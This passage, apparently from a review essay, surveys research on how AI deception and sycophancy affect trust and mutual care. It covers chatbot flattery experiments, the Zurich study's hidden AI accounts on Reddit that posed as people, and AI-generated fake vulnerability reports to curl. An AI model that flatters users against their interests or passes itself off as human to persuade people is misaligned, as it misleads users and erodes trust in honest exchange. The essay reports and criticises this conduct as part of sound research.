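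Results are more promising, though mixed, when people gain experience with a particular machine. Jiang's selectors overcame their initial bias within ten rounds. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (2025), Tan, Li and Wu report that people trusted AI and human partners equally at the start of a repeated trust game, then invested more with the AI and were more willing to invest again after a loss. But Ishowo-Oloko's participants did not overcome their bias in 50 rounds, and telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as a human made no difference.

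Differences in the bots' behaviour may explain the contrast. Jiang's bots returned far more than humans did, round after round, and selectors could compare the two directly. The bot in the prisoner's dilemma learned from its partner's choices and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation after people defected. A player who distrusted it from the start could therefore make it less cooperative and never discover that it had started out cooperative.

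A second reply is that concealment only postpones the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. But if disclosure lowers trust by *d* and exposure lowers it by *e*, someone who cares only about their own reputation will still hide their AI use when the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. If those losses were 16 and 24 points, the threshold would be two thirds, and Dvorak's judges could hardly detect ChatGPT from its decisions at all. Such a person also ignores the harm to others, since every exposed case gives people a reason to doubt those who truthfully say they did the work themselves.

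The cooperation preserved by hiding AI may not be worth much either. Jiang's selectors kept investing when the bots were hidden, but often in the wrong partners. In Dvorak's games, by contrast, the money went to a real person, so that person received less when people became less generous.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people could consent to such deception. A bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. They compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to know who is playing. The comparison is limited because the jury knows what the screen is hiding, while a person talking to a hidden bot may not know that anything is hidden. Bok judges lies by whether a reasonable public would accept them if it knew about them, which would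 at least require the policy to be public.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The law therefore requires disclosure for chatbots and automated callers, and disclosure is the condition in which people cooperated less. The law does not generally require someone to tell a friend that ChatGPT chose their reply, so it mostly does not cover the private delegation in Dvorak's games.

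Jiang and colleagues see support for this law in their results, because labels eventually helped people judge whom to trust. Dvorak and colleagues warn that disclosure alone can backfire, and recommend adding measures that give people grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing. These positions are compatible because the experiments gave people different information. Jiang's selectors saw after every round what each candidate had returned, while Dvorak's players saw a label but never learned how ChatGPT had behaved. A customer who meets a labelled chatbot once is in much the same position as Dvorak's players, and published test results could partly make up for the customer's lack of experience with it.

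## Experiments on empathy, dependence and making peace with others

Experiments on quarrels, comfort and loneliness come closer to mutual care than economic games do, because the players in those games seldom know each other and neither needs looking after. Many of these experiments concern sycophancy, since people now ask chatbots for advice about their friends and relatives.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

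Someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. On the discussion site Reddit, the most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and found fault with the park. The example, which The Decoder reports, comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI approves of what users have done or plan to do. They compared 11 models with human judgements on three sets of texts:

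- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models approved of the user's actions about 48 percentage points more often than human advisers, who approved 39% of the time.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is to blame for a quarrel, the models cleared the user in 51% of cases. The voters had blamed the user in all of them.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47% of the time.

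The main published finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to be the average of these three figures. The Reddit result is weaker than it looks because the models had to give a one-word verdict, and random guessing would also have cleared about half of the users. The comparison with human advisers is more convincing, although it counts only replies that took a clear position, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model.

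In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it, but this tendency had not grown since 2024.

### Whether people still want to make amends

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covered two of them.) In two experiments, participants imagined being the person whom voters had blamed in one of four Reddit quarrels, then read an AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

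Participants rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologize, do something to improve matters, or change something about themselves. The table shows how much the flattering AI changed their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical one:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
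| Imagined quarrel, adviser presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effect was smallest for real quarrels. Judging by the figures, people who had discussed such a quarrel with the flattering chatbot were still slightly more inclined to make amends than not.

In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. These messages are the closest the experiments came to people making peace, but nobody received them. The live chats were about real friends and relatives, but measurement ended with the session, so the results don't show who later apologized or how the other person felt about it.

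Participants trusted the flattering AI more than the critical one, rating its competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to consult it again. They trusted a reply less when told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much either way.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by leaving the other person out. The flattering replies were significantly less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person or to consider that person's point of view. A user who hears only why his own behaviour was understandable may not think about how the other person felt. This analysis was exploratory, though, and the difference could come from the criticism, since it is hard to tell someone that they behaved badly without mentioning the person they hurt.

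In the live experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap between the groups could therefore arise because flattery made people less willing to apologize, criticism made them more willing, or both. Not every apology improves mutual care, either. The experiment deliberately used real quarrels that were ambiguous, so the critical chatbot must have pressed some people to apologize for things that were not their fault.

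### When flattery deceives

An honest friend might also take your side in a quarrel, and often nobody can prove who was at fault. This makes it hard to show that a person who comes away feeling justified holds a false belief. The imagined quarrels provide some evidence, because Reddit voters had judged the user to be at fault, but voters can be wrong.

A clearer false belief concerns the adviser. Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair", and thought its guidance was free from bias, although the researchers had fixed its position before anyone typed a word. They thought they had an outside opinion and got their own opinion back. (People described the critical chatbot in the same terms about as often, and its position was fixed too, so the experiment compared two misleading advisers.)

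Commercial chatbots have no such instruction to approve of everything. But developers train them partly on users' ratings, and people rate flattery highly, so chatbots tend to flatter, which serves the developer's interest in satisfied customers. A chatbot that regularly leads people to mistake agreement for impartial judgement fits the broad definition of AI deception, which requires a goal but no intent. Warm language alone would not fit that definition if the user understood it as kindness.

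Sycophancy is therefore a good test of whether care can fall while trust rises. The results suggest it can, since people trusted the flattering AI more and were less willing to repair a relationship. But Cheng and colleagues measured trust only in the AI, not in the other person or in people generally. A man who decided that his sister had treated him unfairly might have trusted her less as well.

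### Flattery compared with neutral advice or none

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed the lack of a neutral comparison by giving some people a flattering chatbot and others one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment on interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

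This result counts against the idea that flattery makes people forget the other person's side. It suggests that at least some of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the critical chatbot, which may have made people think harder about the person they had hurt. The result isn't conclusive, because a person can see the other side and still feel no need to apologize.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investments, forecasts and several games about sharing and cooperation. In one game, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would double, but there was a 10% chance it would get lost. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own, after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary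 chatbot, or after a similar chat with one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The effect did not differ clearly between moral decisions and others. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it was without any advice, so the extra sycophancy only removed the benefit.

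Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot's arguments and allowed for its habit of agreeing. This is easier when the question is about money than when it is about a quarrel, because in a quarrel the user's opinion of himself is at stake and the chatbot has heard only one side. A smaller gap between people also doesn't mean they are more generous. If the sharing game followed the average pattern, people inclined to give little gave slightly more and people inclined to give a lot gave slightly less, so strangers received about the same amount overall.

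The two teams also seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Among 500 people who tried three chatbots in Ibrahim's research, 54.6% preferred the flattering one to a neutral or a challenging one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if people enjoy the amount of agreement ordinary chatbots already provide but find more of it tiresome or useless.

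### Three weeks of advice from a flattering chatbot

Flattery might also affect relationships by changing what people expect from those close to them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then imagine taking the same problem to someone they would normally confide in. People who used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand than those who used the neutral one (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26).

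In a longer trial, 1,364 people were in one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. The topics were ones in which blind approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Compared with the neutral group:

- The flattering group was less satisfied with its real-life social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70.
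- Its preference for taking personal problems to friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.
- It reported spending about as much time with other people.

People in the flattering group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the loss of satisfaction. This fits the worry that users will come to expect human carers to be as patient as a chatbot. But the loss was small, and people may feel less satisfied with their friends for a few weeks without treating them any differently.

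*Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, by Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), argues that habits people form with chatbots spread through their dealings with one another. Ibrahim's trial could not detect this spread because it questioned only the users. A friend might have noticed that a participant had stopped asking for advice, or had become less patient when giving it. Researchers could survey one friend of each participant before and after the trial, and continue for a year to find out whether small changes in satisfaction lead to fewer visits.

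### The same comforting words from a person and a machine

Deception can also change how people experience the care they receive. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe emotional situations, then showed them sympathetic AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought the replies came from a human. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

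Participants who wanted emotional contact consistently chose a human. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* (undated). This fits the idea that people take warmth as a sign of goodwill mainly when they think it comes from a person.

Hiding AI's role in a message preserves the comfort it gives for as long as nobody suspects AI was involved. But Rubin and colleagues also found that participants who suspected AI help behind a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic and supportive. The researchers did not assign these suspicions at random, so a reply that seemed cold may have caused the suspicion. If suspicion does reduce comfort, hidden AI harms people who write their own messages. Suppose a note of sympathy is worth 10 to a grieving woman if she is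 sure her friend wrote it, and 6 if she is sure a chatbot did. If she thinks the two are equally likely, it is worth 8, even if her friend spent an hour writing it. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* also warns that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume AI writes all of them.

The friend has noticed the woman's grief and responded to it as well as before, but she would feel less cared for if she doubted who wrote the message. This harm comes from reduced trust, unlike the harm to a relationship when flattery persuades someone not to apologize.

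Disclosing AI help can also make advice seem less caring. In an experiment with about 1,050 people, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when its label named AI as the author, and almost the same amount (0.26) when it named a human and AI together. A doctor who admits using AI to improve a letter may therefore seem no more empathic than an AI that wrote the letter alone.

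AI support can still have value despite this penalty. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but lost that advantage when people thought an AI had written them. When both were accurately labeled, people felt equally heard by humans and AI. These are mostly reactions to brief exchanges, though, so they don't show whether anyone will notice if the person needs help again a month later.

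### Four weeks with ChatGPT

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

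The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, found that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Comparing people this way can create a false effect, because voice itself increased daily use, from 4.4 minutes with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. If lonely people talk for longer, someone who types for six minutes a day is probably lonelier than average, while someone who talks to the expressive voice for six minutes is typical. Voice would then seem to relieve loneliness even if it had no effect.

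Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the lack of difference between the conditions doesn't show that it has no effect on loneliness. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out causes such as holidays or the time of year.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. They were lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent and compulsive in their use. News reports have tended to repeat this finding, but the study didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. A man whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for longer because he is lonely and has nobody to go out with. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for a later separation. Heavy use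 may also deepen loneliness, and both could happen in the same person.

In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang cautions against reading the link as simply causal. A fairer test would randomly encourage some people to use the chatbot more and others less. Measuring the same people repeatedly over a longer period, such as 12 months, can also help show whether loneliness or heavy use tends to come first.

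### Texting a stranger, and helping people to comfort one another

In a two-week trial, researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) assigned each of 296 first-semester students one of three daily activities: texting a random fellow student, talking to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or writing one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

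The chatbot didn't make the students lonelier than the journal did, so the trial found no direct harm to them. But texting was the only activity in which two students could help each other. If one student turns to a chatbot instead, another may lose company too, and a study of chatbot users would not include that second student. New students are probably unusually open to making friends, so the advantage of texting a stranger may be smaller for people who are ill, housebound or afraid of other people.

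AI can also help people care for one another. In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online platform where people support one another through emotional difficulties. Some volunteers could ask an AI system for suggestions while writing a reply, such as a phrase that acknowledged the other person's feelings, and decide whether to use or change each one. Replies written with this help scored about 20% higher for empathy, and about 39% higher among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support.

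The scores measure the wording of the replies, not whether anyone in distress felt better or whether the volunteers later comforted others more skilfully without AI help. Rubin's results suggest that people may value such a reply less if they suspect AI involvement. Researchers could give people in need of support either an unaided reply or an assisted one that mentions the AI help, then ask them a week later how they were, to test whether the better wording outweighs that loss.

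## Records from online communities, markets, politics and fraud

Shoppers on Amazon usually have to guess whether an AI wrote a book, whereas researchers running an experiment can tell participants that an AI wrote a text. Amazon requires people who use its self-publishing service to declare AI-generated text, but does not show the declaration to customers.

### Amazon readers who suspect an AI author

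Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for suspicions of AI authorship in reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected in late February and early March 2026. The main analysis covers 863 reviews that gave a book one to three stars. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected an AI author. Dibia counted the 38 reviews (4.4%) that scored 5 or more as accusations.

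| Category | Critical reviews | Share that accused the book of AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 0.8% |

Three titles drew all 13 accusations in the generative AI category. The rate of suspicion among readers in general is probably below 4.4%, because the sample favoured the critical reviews that other shoppers had found most helpful and included extra one-star reviews. Two of the 38 also did not mention AI. One, from 2018, suggested that the author had not personally written the book, which at that time would have meant a human ghostwriter.

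Of the remaining 36 reviewers, eight pointed mainly to the style, such as frequent dashes, and seven to shallow content. Another seven gave no evidence. Only four noticed things such as AI-made pictures in a colouring book, and three doubted that the author existed.

In reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, readers also suspected an AI author 13.0% of the time for books about AI, compared with 4.4% for books about history, self-help and gardening. Reading about AI may make people think of AI authorship, or books about AI may contain AI text more often. Readers were more suspicious of self-published books than of those from established publishers, which fits the second explanation.

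At least two accusations were false, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. A reviewer in 2024 thought an AI had written most of a book from 2018, and another in 2025 thought a book from 2019 read like something copied from ChatGPT. The number of wrongly accused authors could be much higher, because nobody knows which of the newer books contain AI text.

The ratings barely reflected the suspicion. The most-accused book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 ratings and reviews, although half of the 18 critical reviews in the sample accused it. Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, which would exclude any book whose sales suspicion had ruined.

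The harm here is to trust in particular authors, some of whom may have deserved to lose it. An author who did write the book loses credit for it and can't easily prove they wrote it.

### Suspicion of other people online

People suspect other social media users of being bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed the logs of Botometer, a service that let people check whether a Twitter account looked automated. Its users mostly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than celebrity or new accounts.

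The checked accounts later stopped posting more often than comparable accounts did. Suspicion may have driven some people away, but checking an account doesn't mean accusing its owner, who may never have known about the check. Twitter may also have removed some of the accounts, and people who argue about politics may be more likely both to have their accounts checked and to tire of the site.

People can be too confident in their ability to detect AI. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), most survey respondents believed they could tell AI-written posts from human ones, but interviewees often struggled to. A confident member who guesses wrong will either trust an AI-written post or snub a person who was trying to help.

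Precautions against AI deception also burden honest people. For *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) collected 4,426 posts and comments about AI from a Reddit forum for professors. Many described students handing in AI-written work, and members discussed oral exams and moving assignments into the classroom. Students who wrote their own essays would have to take those exams too. Collins selected posts that mentioned AI, so they can't be used to estimate how many professors distrust their students.

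### Koko's AI-assisted messages of support

Koko is a mental health service where people ask other users for support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Gizmodo reported that helpers could have the model draft a reply, which they could then edit, send or reject.

Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Morris as reporting that people rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times halved to well under a minute. But Morris wrote that "it didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt weird and empty.

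Many people on Twitter objected to the experiment. Morris then told Gizmodo that Koko explained the bot to users when they joined, and that AI-assisted replies carried a notice that the helper had written them with Koko Bot. New Scientist updated its article *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) after Morris clarified the details. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, still lists the case under a heading that says Koko misled participants.

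It is therefore unclear whether Koko deceived anyone. Someone in distress may overlook a notice, but that is different from Koko concealing the bot. Morris's two statements are also hard to reconcile. If every assisted reply carried a notice, the people who rated those replies highly had already been told about the bot, so it isn't clear what they learned later. Morris's own account, which is also the source of the figures, doesn't settle this.

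Any harm was mainly to care. A quick reply can relieve someone in distress, but the experiments with labelled messages suggest that part of the comfort comes from knowing that another person spent time on it. The Koko case provides less evidence about trust, because the complaints Gizmodo described came from Twitter users, not Koko users.

Suspicion of AI may also fall on helpers who don't use it. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for online peer support, expected that people would start to doubt every comment once they knew such a tool existed. One imagined a member wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The study calls this "authorship spillover". It would harm both trust and care, as in the earlier example of the grieving woman who doubts her friend's note. So far, this is a prediction by people considering the tool, not a measured effect.

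### The University of Zurich's hidden accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to people.

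*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous abstract, describes the experiment. Some replies drew only on the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second AI system had guessed from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The tailored replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the untailored ones 17%, and those from the model trained on successful comments 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people who disliked an AI reply were more likely to delete their post, the AI would look more persuasive than it was. A delta also records a concession made during a debate, and the change of view may not last.

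Many of the replies relied on lies about who was speaking. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal identity, such as a profession or an experience. (A language model did the coding, and the researchers found no systematic errors in a sample of 100 comments.)

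The researchers also gave false information to the AI system that guessed people's traits. They told it that the users had given informed consent, according to the instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The experiment deceived the posters, the other readers of the threads, and the moderators, whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments. According to the researchers, no user raised a concern that an AI had written the replies. The community found out only because the researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April.

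The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologized and said they would neither publish the results nor use the data again.

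The clearest harm was to trust. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still believe they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch commented that this trust had been misplaced from the start, which may be true of some accounts. Another replied that if such AI became common, they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind, which would mean also disregarding people who argue honestly.

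The deception also put reciprocity at risk. The forum works because some members take the trouble to write a good argument and others give it a fair hearing. Jaidka and Ahmed read the protests as a sign that online communities depend on expectations of authenticity and reciprocity. The protests show that people were angry, but they don't show whether people later behaved differently. Researchers could check by counting replies and deltas on the forum before and after 26 April 2025 and comparing the change with the change on a similar forum.

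Trust in scientists may also have suffered. The moderators said they were glad to help researchers who asked first, and they listed studies the forum had taken part in. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which did not require deceiving its members.

### Invented security flaws in curl

The harm to curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, was easier to count. Anyone can read, use and help improve curl's code, and volunteers do much of the work. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg.

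By then the project was receiving about two reports a week. Around 20% were what Stenberg called "AI slop", and only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability. The developers had to investigate each claim, because ignoring a true one could leave users open to attack.

Obvious slop can't explain all of this. Without the 20% of reports that were obvious slop, only about 6% would have described real flaws, well below the roughly 15% that was normal in 2024. Stenberg suspected that AI had written many of the other bad reports too. In later slides, Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of reports were slop but noted that the exact rate was hard to assess.

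According to Stenberg's slides, many senders believed they had found something because they could not tell the AI's falsehoods from facts. Others hid their use of AI. Curl added a form asking whether the sender had used AI, and LWN reports that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banning senders failed because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little.

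Curl shut down its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The developers could no longer trust that a detailed report came from someone who had done the work, and honest researchers lost their reward for helping. The volunteers also lost hours they had meant to give to curl's users.

The deception then largely stopped, but the extra work continued. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and developers of many other open-source projects told him they saw the same trend.

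The end of the bounty may have put off people who only wanted money. But other projects improved at about the same time, which suggests better AI tools were at least part of the reason. Stenberg expected the flood of accurate reports to overload developers even more. Honest and useful AI can also exhaust the people who maintain something everyone uses, if they get no extra help.

### Emergency calls in a cloned voice

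A fraudster who clones a relative's voice relies on the victim's readiness to help. In the earlier calculation about pleas for help, a person helps as long as the chance of a fake stays below *v*/(*v* + *L*), where *v* is the value of helping and *L* is the loss if the plea is fake. For a close relative, *v* is very high. If a grandmother values getting her grandson out of trouble at 800 and would lose 200 to a fraud, her threshold is 80%, so she has reason to send the money even if she thinks the call is probably fake.

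The grandmother would do better to hang up and ring her grandson, which is easy to do. To stop her, the caller says that there is no time and that nobody else must know. The more she cares about her grandson, the more doubt she will overlook.

Official figures give only a rough idea of the losses. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. That total covers all the online crime that people reported to the centre, and much of the money went to investment fraud and to criminals who impersonated businesses by email. It does not separate out losses to cloned voices, or to cloned voices of relatives in particular.

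Even a separate category for AI fraud would be unreliable. Victims rarely have a recording of the call, and a frightened parent on a bad line may mistake a human impersonator for their child, so some victims would report a cloned voice where there was none. Others are too ashamed to report the fraud, or don't suspect that AI was used.

In the best-documented case, a company employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) in January 2024 after joining a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The other people on the call were deepfakes. Police investigated, so there is better evidence that the fraudsters used AI than in most family cases. The employee was following an apparent order from a superior rather than trying to rescue someone, and the direct harm was to the company's money and to trust among colleagues.

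Calls that imitate a relative can harm trust and care together, as when the grandmother later hung up on her real grandson.

### Campaign fakes and denials of real recordings

In the 2026 American elections, campaigns have openly used AI-made likenesses of their opponents. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas, in which a realistic AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, makes remarks about sex, God and Christianity. Talarico had made similar remarks, but the advertisement changed some of the wording and left out some context.

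A viewer who knew that the Talarico in the video was fake could therefore still be misled into assuming that the words were exact quotations. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that people may also keep a bad feeling about a politician from a video they know is synthetic.

Other cases were less deceptive or are disputed. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, benefited from cartoonish AI videos that few people could have mistaken for real footage. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement by a Republican candidate for governor because it lacked a warning label. The candidate called the advertisement satire.

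Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, told Walker that the main danger of such videos is that dishonest people will dismiss real ones as fake, rather than that voters will be fooled. The survey experiments on the liar's dividend found that such dismissals can work, at least against written reports. People have tried this with real recordings. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected this as a reason to avoid questions about them. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at a rally in Detroit, though thousands of people had attended the rally and news organizations had filmed it.

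Strong evidence contradicted both denials, which is partly why they are well known. Neither case shows how many people believed the denial, or whether a plain "that never happened" would have worked as well. A false denial would be more dangerous and much harder to document if the footage were the only evidence of the event.

The harm in these cases is to trust in institutions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. None of the campaign cases includes evidence that voters became less willing to help one another.

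### What never enters the record

Most of these cases became public in unusual ways. Koko's founder announced the experiment, and the Zurich researchers admitted theirs. Curl's developers could test each claim against the code, but a person reading a stranger's life story has no similar way to check it. If the Zurich team had kept quiet, its deception might have gone undetected.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how much deception there is, because a case is recorded only if someone notices and reports it. Suppose AI deceives people 1,000 times in a year, and they notice 20% of the deceptions and report half of those. The record will contain 100 cases. If deception then quadruples, but better fakes cut the share that people notice to 5%, the record will still contain 100. The record can also grow without any increase in deception if news coverage teaches people to report more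 of what they notice.

Journalists add a further bias because they are more likely to report a $25 million theft than a routine message from a chatbot that a customer mistook for a clerk. Frequent small deceptions could have a larger combined effect on how people treat strangers than the dramatic cases do, or hardly any effect, and we can't tell which by studying only the dramatic cases.

These cases also don't show a change across a society. Each concerns a single forum, project, company or campaign, and the people involved may be unusual. Members of r/changemyview like to argue with strangers, and few people ever report a flaw in curl. Even if trust collapsed in one of these places, its members might move their conversations elsewhere.

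A decline in mutual care is the harm least likely to leave a record. A person who pays a fraudster can file a complaint, but someone whose plea for help goes unanswered usually doesn't find out whether the reader was suspicious, busy or indifferent.

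## Surveys and panel studies of whole populations

Surveys of random samples can reach people who never report a fraud or join an experiment. If AI deception had made a whole population less trusting or less helpful, repeated surveys should show the change. They would also reflect the effects of elections, recessions and other events in the same years.

### Trust in government information and who governs

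AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the news agency The Associated Press and the research institute NORC. In July and August 2026, it asked 1,036 American adults how much they trusted various sources of information about the government. Its report, *State of the Facts 2026*, says that 44% trusted federal agencies at least a moderate amount, down from 48% in 2024. Polls of this size can differ by nearly six points by chance, so that fall is uncertain. The share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust fell more clearly, from 18% to 11%.

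The national figures hide much larger movements within the parties. The table shows the share of each group with at least moderate trust:

| | 2020, Trump in office | 2024, Biden in office | 2026, Trump in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| All adults | 50% | 48% | 44% |

(One slide in AP-NORC's report describes the party figures as shares with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but its chart and press release show that they include moderate trust.)

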